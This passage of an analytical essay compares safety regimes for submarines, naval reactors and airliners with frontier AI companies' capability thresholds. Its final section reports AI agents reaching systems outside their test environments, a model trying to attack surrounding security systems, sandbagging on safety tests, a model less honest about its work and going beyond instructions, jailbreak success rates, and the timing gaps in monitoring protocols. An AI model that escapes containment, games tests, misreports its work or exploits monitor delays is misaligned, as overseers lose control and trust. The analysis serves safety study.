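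The submarine must then stay certified through decades of repairs. If a mechanic opens the valve to replace a seal, the work re-enters the certified boundary and so falls under re-entry control. Someone must authorise and plan the job, the people who do it and test it must sign for it, and an independent reviewer must check the records before the job is closed. The Navy also inspects critical parts for wear and ageing at set intervals, and can forbid the submarine to submerge if a crew or shipyard misses an inspection.

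In a functional audit, auditors examine whether a shipyard's methods can produce compliant work. In a certification audit, they examine one submarine by sampling records broadly and tracing at least three critical components in detail. For each component, they ask who installed it, who inspected it, and where to find that person's training records and the metal's test results.

If 2% of a boat's critical parts had bad records, an auditor who picked three parts at random would have only a 6% chance of finding one of them. This part of the audit is therefore a poor way to find individual faults. It is more useful for testing whether the shipyard's record-keeping works at all, and for making workers expect that somebody may check. According to NASA, the scrutiny does make people more careful.

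The managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a SUBSAFE requirement. They have to ask the technical authority, which may attach conditions. For example, a submarine with a flaw might have to stay at shallower depths until a shipyard repairs it. The depth limit restores some of the margin the flaw took away.

The Navy's stated aim in certifying a submarine is "maximum reasonable assurance" that the boat is watertight and can recover. This standard of evidence requires officials to have a documented reason to believe that each part inside the boundary meets its requirement, and to have followed up every known exception. It falls short of proof, since inspectors can miss flaws and people can sign for work they did badly. It also doesn't require anyone to calculate how often a certified submarine would sink.

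That evidence shows only that the boat meets its requirements. The Navy relies on experience to get the requirements right. It changed the original criterion 37 times in eleven years before issuing the full manual in 1974, and each new class of submarine starts from the specifications of earlier ones. This works well for dangers that resemble past ones, but less well for new technology, where there is little experience to draw on.

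### The record, and what it hid

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the forty years up to Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. Sullivan also said the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but investigators have never agreed on what sank Scorpion, so this point is much weaker than the submarine's lack of certification.

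The improvement is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it. The earlier period includes many small, primitive boats, and submarine design, navigation and training all improved in the meantime. The best evidence for the program is that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine.

In 1984 the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE, and the following year it set up an independent office to audit the work. The auditors found discrepancies inside the boundary, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to the work of a senior review group, which found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements, and had become lax about tracking how each submarine was put together.

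The program had suffered no losses, so its loss record gave no sign of the decay, but audits could find it by examining the paperwork and hardware directly. The Navy concluded that safety offices need enough authority to resist outside pressure. It also began using its failures to train people. In annual training, headquarters staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

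### Titan

The Navy has a sister program to SUBSAFE for small deep-diving craft, including the research submersible Alvin. OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, had no such check on its submersible Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard.

Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, an unusual choice for carrying people to that depth. No classification society (a private body that inspects vessels against published rules) had approved it. OceanGate had argued publicly that certifying an innovative design would take too long, and that most accidents came from operating mistakes, which certification would not prevent. The second point is partly right, because certification is a poor guide to how a crew will behave, but it does not justify leaving the hull's strength unchecked.

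The company relied heavily on monitoring instead of certification. Acoustic sensors and strain gauges on the hull were meant to detect damage early enough for the pilot to surface. This can work only if damage is clearly detectable well before the hull fails, and if someone knows which readings mean that the dive should end or the hull should be retired.

A warning came in July 2022, when people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from a dive. The strain readings changed afterwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that layers of the hull had separated, and that OceanGate misinterpreted its data and kept using the vessel. The board also found that OceanGate did not know the hull's actual strength because of its engineering process. The US Coast Guard's investigators called the accident preventable and blamed, among other things, inadequate design, certification,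 maintenance and inspection.

The Navy also monitors its hulls through the periodic inspections, but it has already established what the hull can withstand and written down what result an inspector may accept. OceanGate had no reliable figure for its hull's original strength, so it could not tell how much margin was left after the bang. Like the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, the company was under no obligation to act on bad news.

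### Reactors designed for the worst credible case

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and ran it for more than three decades. Eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, he explained his methods to a subcommittee of Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979). He said his engineers designed for the "worst credible set of circumstances" and did not rely on a statistical approach, which he described as dealing in average or probable conditions.

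That is not quite fair to probabilistic methods, since a PRA is mostly about improbable conditions. But Rickover was testifying about design, and his point holds there. A pipe that is only strong enough for average pressure will burst when the pressure is above average. Deciding what is "credible" still involves judging likelihood, as it did for the civilian regulators.

Rickover wanted caution built into the design from the start. He thought that engineers who begin with a weak basic design have to compensate with complicated features, which make the plant less reliable. He used ordinary water as the coolant because its properties were well known, and he chose materials with a track record in the same kind of use. That rule would have counted against Titan's hull. He had a prototype of the same design running on land, where engineers could test it under the disturbances a ship would meet.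 The plant had to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operators.

He also refused to give up safety margin in the radiation shielding, though people often pressed him to reduce it to make submarines smaller and lighter. He told Congress that taking 100 tons of shielding out of a typical submarine would make the boat 2% lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

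Even this program estimates likelihoods. NASA (2003), in a second report on its exchange with the Navy, describes the main safety analysis of a naval reactor. Analysts take scenarios from operating experience and from the guidance for civilian plants. In these scenarios, the reactor either produces too much power or gets too little cooling. Analysts first assess how likely system failures are, then evaluate deterministically how each could affect the public.

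This differs from a PRA because the likelihood estimate comes first, and the consequences are then calculated by the fixed-limit method. The Navy classifies the analyses, so outsiders can't tell how unlikely a failure has to be before analysts set it aside, and therefore can't judge how much the program depends on its probabilities. The NRC and its advisory committee, the only outside bodies that assess the plants' safety, do review the analyses for new designs.

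The rest of the submarine is also assessed with a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods. In its 2002 report, NASA called the Navy's quantitative safety assessments "essentially deterministic" and found little use of PRA. But engineers at Electric Boat, one of the two American submarine builders, predicted failure rates for equipment and people, drew fault trees, and placed hazards on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence. Maintenance planners used reliability data from several classes of submarine to relax very cautious schedules from the late 1960s, much as the owner of a power reactor might ask to test a pump less often.

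The Navy preferred to govern software by rules. The Virginia class was the first in which computers do most of the steering and diving. A team drew up ten rules for controlling critical functions such as flood control and emergency blowing. The overriding requirement was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. This requirement applies however reliable anyone believes the software to be, so nobody has to defend an estimate of the software's failure probability.

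By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This excellent record shows, with 95% confidence, only that accidents happen less often than about once in 1,800 reactor-years. To show by experience alone that they were rarer than once in 10,000, the NRC's benchmark for core damage, the Navy would have needed about 30,000 reactor-years without one. The record also combines 27 plant designs, some of which may be safer than others. Confidence in the reactors therefore has to come mostly from their design and from how people build and run them.

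Unlike SUBSAFE, the reactor program has no separate office that certifies work and can block it. The head of its safety section is one of about 25 section heads and has no special veto. Engineers in every section are responsible for the safety of their own decisions, and disagreements they can't settle go to the admiral in charge. Both arrangements have worked well, so the Navy's experience doesn't show that an independent safety office is always necessary. It may matter more that in each program someone with technical knowledge can stop the work, and that managers can't trade safety requirements for time or money.

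### When a safe reactor endangers the boat

Civilian reactor designers treat a shutdown as the safe response to nearly any doubt, since the owner of a plant that shuts down needlessly loses only some electricity output, which the grid replaces. Rickover pointed out that a ship has no grid to take over, so he required enough redundancy that the failure of one component would neither damage the reactor nor shut it down. A civilian designer must also prevent such a failure from damaging the reactor, but preventing the shutdown is mostly a matter of money.

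The conflict is worse because failures elsewhere in a submarine leave much less time to respond than reactor failures do. NASA's 2003 report notes that naval reactors have large margins and long response times, so failures are unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. If the reactor trips while the submarine is deep and flooding, the reactor is probably safe for a good while, but the crew may have only minutes to surface.

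An event tree drawn for the reactor alone would miss this, because a successful shutdown is one of its good endings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a submarine has two needless trips a year and spends 5% of its time so deep that losing propulsion is dangerous. Suppose also that in one such case out of 1,000 the crew cannot recover. The boat is then lost

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$$

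times a year, or once in 10,000 years. That equals the NRC's benchmark for core damage, yet the reactor has done exactly what its designers intended every time.

The calculation also shows where engineers and crews can intervene. They can make needless trips rarer, for instance by requiring two channels to agree. They can limit the submarine's depth and speed, so that it spends less time where a loss of power is dangerous. Or they can improve the chance of recovery without the reactor, as SUBSAFE does when it certifies the ballast system. Moving the set points further out would make needless trips rarer too, but it would also reduce the reactor's own margin.

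Operating procedures can create the same conflict. In Thresher's time, operators closed the main steam valves after a shutdown so that the turbines would not cool the reactor too fast, which would stress the thick metal of its vessel. But the plant still held heat that could have driven the boat for a short while. The rule was sensible for the reactor but too strict for a submarine in trouble. After Thresher was lost, the reactor program relaxed its procedures to make the whole boat safer, letting crews use some of the remaining heat and restart the reactor sooner.

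No single American program covers both flooding and reactor accidents. NASA's chart of submarine hazards lists them separately, each under its own technical authority. This separation keeps responsibilities clear and lets SUBSAFE concentrate on a short list of aims, but a reactor shutdown at depth starts in the reactor program's area and does its harm in SUBSAFE's. The Navy recognises the problem, and the reactor program's sections have to manage their connections with the SUBSAFE boundary. Preventing such an accident still depends on two organisations understanding each other.

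In 2009, the British Ministry of Defence's own nuclear safety regulator considered both dangers together when it advised on the reactor for the submarines that would replace the Vanguard class. The options included a version of the existing plant, the PWR2, and a new design, the PWR3. The regulator found that existing British plants fell well short of good practice in two respects. One was their vulnerability to a loss-of-coolant accident, which could release radioactive material and endanger the crew and people nearby. The other was control of the submarine's depth after an emergency shutdown.

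The second finding is more unusual for a nuclear regulator because it made the submarine's survival part of the test of the reactor. A reactor could meet every limit on fuel temperature and still do badly on that part. In 2011 the government chose the PWR3, partly because it was safer. The first submarine to carry one, HMS Dreadnought, is not due to enter service until the early 2030s.

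## Airliners: no single failure, and one in a billion

An airliner in flight, like a submarine at depth, can't simply shut down when something goes wrong, so its designers have to keep it flying through failures. The American rule for most of its systems, section 25.1309 in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, puts a fixed limit and a risk estimate in the same clause. A catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single failure, and it must be extremely improbable.

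The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, did not combine the single-failure and probability requirements until August 2024. The older text, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable but did not mention single failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice announcing the new rule, says the agency inadvertently dropped the single-failure requirement in 1970. Manufacturers still followed it as industry practice, and a separate rule made it explicit for flight controls.

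### Where one in a billion comes from

Engineers call a failure extremely improbable if they don't expect it to happen even once in the combined working lives of all airplanes of one type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on complying with the rule, translates this into an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

That number dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working out how to certify Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

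1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the airplane's systems, so on the new airplane such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard to check that total would be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

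$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The figure of 100 failure conditions was a convenient assumption, and the total risk depends on it. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which fits the definition. But 100 such conditions would cause about six accidents. The FAA does not treat the one-in-a-billion limit as a target for the accident rate. It has kept the limit because airplanes designed under the whole method, including the ban on single failures, have been acceptably safe in service.

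Data on how often components fail are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the one-in-a-billion limit. Manufacturers cannot confirm so small a probability by testing, and neither can the makers of reactor software.

### What the severity class decides

Before engineers calculate anything, they carry out a functional hazard assessment. For each function, such as moving the rudder or displaying the airspeed, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They then assign each failure to one of five classes.

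| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the pilots | One in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | One in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to do their tasks reliably, or a small number of deaths | One in 10 million |
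| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | One in a billion, and never from a single failure |

The class also determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. For a major failure, the FAA will usually accept a review of the design together with a good service record for similar equipment. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally requires a detailed quantitative analysis. Software receives stricter checks during development if its failure would be more severe.

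Engineers choose the class by judgment, a process the FAA calls "necessarily qualitative". They may put a failure in a milder class if the pilots would recognise it and could deal with it without exceptional skill or strength. The agency does not consider it feasible to estimate how often pilots make mistakes. The analysis therefore assumes that pilots will carry out any response that specialists judge to be reasonable, which in effect gives their success a probability of 1.

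### A part that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a single rod connects the pilots' controls to the surface that raises and lowers the nose, and the airplane crashes if the rod breaks. Engineers calculate that the rod will break once in 10 billion flight hours. That rate is a tenth of the numerical limit, but the design is still unacceptable because one broken part would destroy the airplane.

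A second design has two rods, either of which is enough on its own. Each breaks once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check both before every one-hour flight. If the rods fail independently, both will break on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. The risk is the same as with the first design, but this design can pass.

An ordinary fleet's service record can show within a few years whether rods break once in 100,000 hours, but the figure of one in 10 billion can only come from a calculation, which assumes sound metal and correct maintenance.

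Now suppose that poor steel makes all the rods break 1,000 times as often as the engineers expected. The airplane with one rod crashes once in 10 million hours, and the first sign of trouble is a crash. The airplane with two rods is in more danger, because both rods now break on one flight in 10,000. But for every flight on which both break, about 200 end with one broken rod and a safe landing. Mechanics would almost certainly discover the bad steel before anyone died.

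Some manufacturers want an exception for very reliable parts. While the FAA was writing a related rule in 2024 on system failures that affect the airplane's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked it to exempt single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing opposed the exception. The FAA refused, saying the exception would reduce safety and conflict with its other rules.

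The ban has exceptions. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but the FAA does not let them use probabilities to reach that conclusion. Separate rules cover the main structure and engine parts that burst out of their casing, because an aircraft can't carry backups for parts such as its wings. A "single failure" also includes any group of failures that engineers can't show to be independent. For example, if one bursting tyre could cut both rods, the rods count as one part.

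### Failures that nobody notices

The two-rod design depends on somebody noticing the first break. Many backups, like the idle pump at a reactor, can fail unnoticed between inspections, which may leave an airplane one failure away from a crash. The FAA says its rules before 2024 did not prevent it from certifying such a design.

The 2024 rule requires designers to eliminate these hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to minimize how long they can go unnoticed. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to scheduled inspections. If the safety analysis depends on an inspection, airlines may have to carry it out to keep the airplane airworthy.

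The rule is stricter when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show three things:

- Further protection against the combination would be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The probability that the hidden failure is present is no more than one in 1,000.

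In an example from the FAA, a backup fails four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that it has failed is 0.004. The main part fails once in 10 million hours, which is once in 4 million flights of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two chances of failure gives one catastrophe in a billion flights, which satisfies the numerical limit. The FAA would still refuse the design because 0.004 is four times the permitted chance of a hidden failure. Checking the backup every 250 hours would reduce that chance to the permitted 0.001.

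Another combination in the example is only half as likely. Mechanics would find its hidden failure within ten hours, but the other part fails twice in 100,000 hours. If the backup had already failed, the airplane would be too close to disaster, so this design does not pass either.

These extra limits are needed because one in a billion is an average. If most airplanes in a fleet have almost no risk, the fleet can meet that average even when a few are one failure away from a crash, and passengers on those few face a much higher risk.

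The FAA first proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover failures that were dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement for pairs of failures and moved the rest into guidance. Europe had adopted similar rules in 2020, so the change cost manufacturers little.

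### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose too easy to raise when it was already high. MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

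In its hazard assessment, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor, but did not change the classification.

The rules allow a single fault to cause a failure classed as "major", so they allowed the design to use only one sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the design met all the certification requirements. They blamed the assumptions about how pilots would respond and an incomplete review of what else would be happening in the cockpit.

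Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds, pull the nose up, correct the tail, and cut power to the tail's motor if the tail kept moving. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this response by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to find one problem among several. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

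Boeing had a warning in 2012, when, according to a congressional investigation, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

The "major" classification relied on pilots to recover almost every time. Suppose a sensor triggers MCAS by mistake once in 100,000 hours, the most that the class allows. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover. Nobody had evidence that pilots were that reliable. A Lion Air crew recovered from such a failure the day before the first crash, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, but the next two crews to face one did not.

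In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not fix the problem. The estimate assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The agency had already reminded pilots how to cut off the tail motor, and it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. Like TEPCO's wave calculation, the estimate was good enough to justify stronger action than it led to.

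### Did the fixed rule fail?

The ban on single failures was never applied to MCAS. If Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, without any calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an "egregious" case of engineers not dealing with the hazards of one faulty sensor. This differs from the flood that nobody had listed, because engineers knew that such sensors fail and had considered an unwanted activation, but underestimated its severity.

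Boeing misapplied the rule, but the rule itself also has a weakness. It depends on someone first deciding how severe a failure is, and that decision can include an untested belief about pilots. The older rule for flight controls had a similar weakness. It required an airplane to survive failures "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength", which also depends on a judgment about what pilots can do. Manufacturers make the initial judgment, and they save money if a function does not need redundancy. The FAA could have challenged Boeing's judgment, but an international panel of regulators found that the agency had not been fully aware of how MCAS worked.

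The numerical limit didn't help either, because it depends on the same classification. By calling the failure "major", Boeing avoided the ban on single failures and raised the permitted frequency from one in a billion to one in 100,000. This mistake was a common-cause failure in the safety assessment, because it disabled two protections that look independent.

In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesigned MCAS and let the MAX return to service. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots also have to practise in a simulator. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, and Europe's regulator pressed Boeing to add a third source for the angle.

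Congress also passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer records of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots must respond. Under the 2024 guidance, engineers who count on pilots to make a failure less severe should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all. In complex cases, the engineers may need to check their assumptions in a simulator or in flight. If pilots can't be expected to respond in time, the design has to change. These changes help, but the ban on single failures still covers only those classed as catastrophic. One faulty part can still bring down an airliner if the manufacturer classes its failure one level too low and the FAA doesn't notice.

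## Frontier AI companies: capability thresholds, safety cases and the record of 2026

Frontier AI developers also sort their products into classes that determine how much protection each one needs, and as with airliner systems, the manufacturer makes the first judgment. The classes depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies that set such thresholds, which they wrote themselves and can change.

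### What OpenAI measures, and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat without human help |
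| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable assistant for every OpenAI researcher would | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 |

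A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do harm before release. For all three abilities, OpenAI's instruction at the Critical level was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Experts may then investigate further. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, along with a second report that lists the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk.

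The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. In the US Navy's submarine program, by contrast, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a safety requirement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company denies.

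The list of three tracked abilities resembles a reactor's design basis and can have similar gaps. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, severe, new, measurable by OpenAI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Reactor designers left out accidents they did not find credible, but they had no reason to leave one out because it was hard to measure. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that don't yet qualify, including "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Sandbagging could also make the tests for every other danger give wrong results.

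The framework gives no probability of harm, either as an estimate or as a limit. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach, but the framework does not fix those levels. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

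According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the other two companies' policies had a similar structure. Anthropic could escalate high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. For models that might pursue the wrong goals, it planned to argue that it had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels", a phrase with no number attached. Google DeepMind used "alert thresholds". When a model reached one, internal councils would review and approve a response plan.

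### A test score and a reactor set point

A capability threshold, like the set point that shuts down a reactor, is meant to make people or machines act when a measured value gets too high. Reactor engineers can calculate how far below the pressure limit the set point must be, but AI developers can't calculate the equivalent margin for a capability threshold.

The first difficulty is that a test score is only indirectly related to harm. Engineers can calculate the stress on a vessel's steel from the pressure inside it, but a high score on a cyber test leads to harm only if the model can do the same things outside the test, somebody wants to misuse it (or the model acts harmfully on its own), and the safeguards fail. A company could measure the model's ability perfectly and still know little about the other conditions.

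The measurement is also uncertain. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 20 problems in a test. If those problems are a random sample of the ones that matter, its true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. More problems would narrow the range but would not show whether the test resembles real attacks.

Some errors bias the score in one direction. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities. Engineers can easily correct for a pressure sensor's known error, but nobody knows how much an AI test underestimates a model. Leaked answers can also make scores too high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of problems about turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more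 recently. A perfect score also can't distinguish a model that only just solves every problem from one that could do much more.

Developers also don't know how quickly a model's capabilities can rise. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced its first Critical model in September. A reactor's designers can calculate the fastest credible rise in pressure and leave enough margin for the control rods to drop. AI developers have no equivalent way to calculate how much more the next model will be able to do.

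Unlike the designers of submarines and airliners, AI developers have a fairly safe state to fall back on. They lose time and money if they stop a training run, but a stopped run doesn't need cooling the way a shut-down reactor does. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is harder. However, a reactor trips automatically within seconds, while crossing a capability threshold starts a discussion among people whose company has a commercial interest in the answer.

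### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. The main results had come in over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. This was a sensible use of an imprecise measurement, because OpenAI acted when Astra might have crossed the threshold rather than waiting for proof that it had.

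By then, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached computer systems outside their test environments. The developers had assumed, but not shown, that the test environments would contain the agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring one of the models because it had underestimated what the model could do.

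OpenAI set out its new protections on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some of the changes would look familiar to a nuclear engineer:

- OpenAI redesigned its networks so that the compromise of one task or supporting service would not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet. This is close to a single failure criterion.
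- Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.
- For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Stopping when in doubt is the fail-safe principle, though it depends on people to carry it out.

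The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It is also slow compared with a reactor's protection system. If both half-hours run their full length, an agent could keep working for an hour after it first did something suspicious.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it had found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

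The restrictions applied mainly to cybersecurity work. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with more defenders to follow. Monitors in the public version could stop work that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Like needless reactor trips, these false alarms interrupt useful work, which gives a company a reason to make its monitors less sensitive.

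It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to its own framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could argue that the necessary safeguards were in place by then, but the framework had never defined the Critical standard, so outsiders had nothing to check that claim against. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached it, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

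### How strong was the evidence for the safeguards?

OpenAI published some test results along with its decision. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in 12 still got through. If an attacker could make eight independent attempts of the same quality, the chance that at least one would work is

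$$1 - 0.915^8 \approx 0.51$$

OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with separate detectors on the conversation and monitoring for suspicious accounts, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may still fail. How much these extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. A request disguised as legitimate defensive work might fool the model and the detector for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure.

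Another test examined whether a model faced with a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests, which determines how high the true rate could be despite a result of zero. Zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an attempt.

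OpenAI had also designed the test to look for behaviour it already knew about. Astra's perfect result is therefore good evidence that training had suppressed that behaviour, but weaker evidence about anything OpenAI had not thought to test. The repair at the Kahl reactor had the same limitation, because it removed one fault out of an unknown number.

Results for one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far, meaning that it most reliably did what people intended. By the end of September, the company had cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. The cancellation was a good decision, but it had little to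 do with capability thresholds, because the problem was the model's behaviour, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

In November OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, available at first only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so defenders have a lot to gain from such a model. But because the model is meant to help users find and exploit flaws, refusing such requests can't be its main safeguard, and its safety depends much more on how well OpenAI vets those users.

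### Promises to stop

Early company policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitment to pause. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Critics objected that a safety commitment is most useful under competitive pressure, and that Anthropic had dropped its commitment because competition had made it hard to keep.

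OpenAI's framework has a milder provision of the same kind. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

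Nuclear rules contain nothing like this. The temperature limit for a plant's fuel does not rise because a neighbouring plant runs hotter. But the companies' argument has some force when the danger is misuse. Shutting down a reactor removes the risk of an accident there, whereas withdrawing an AI model removes much less risk if criminals can get equivalent help from a competitor's model. The argument is weaker for accidents during training, when a model might escape its developer's control, because pausing removes the risk from that model whatever competitors do.

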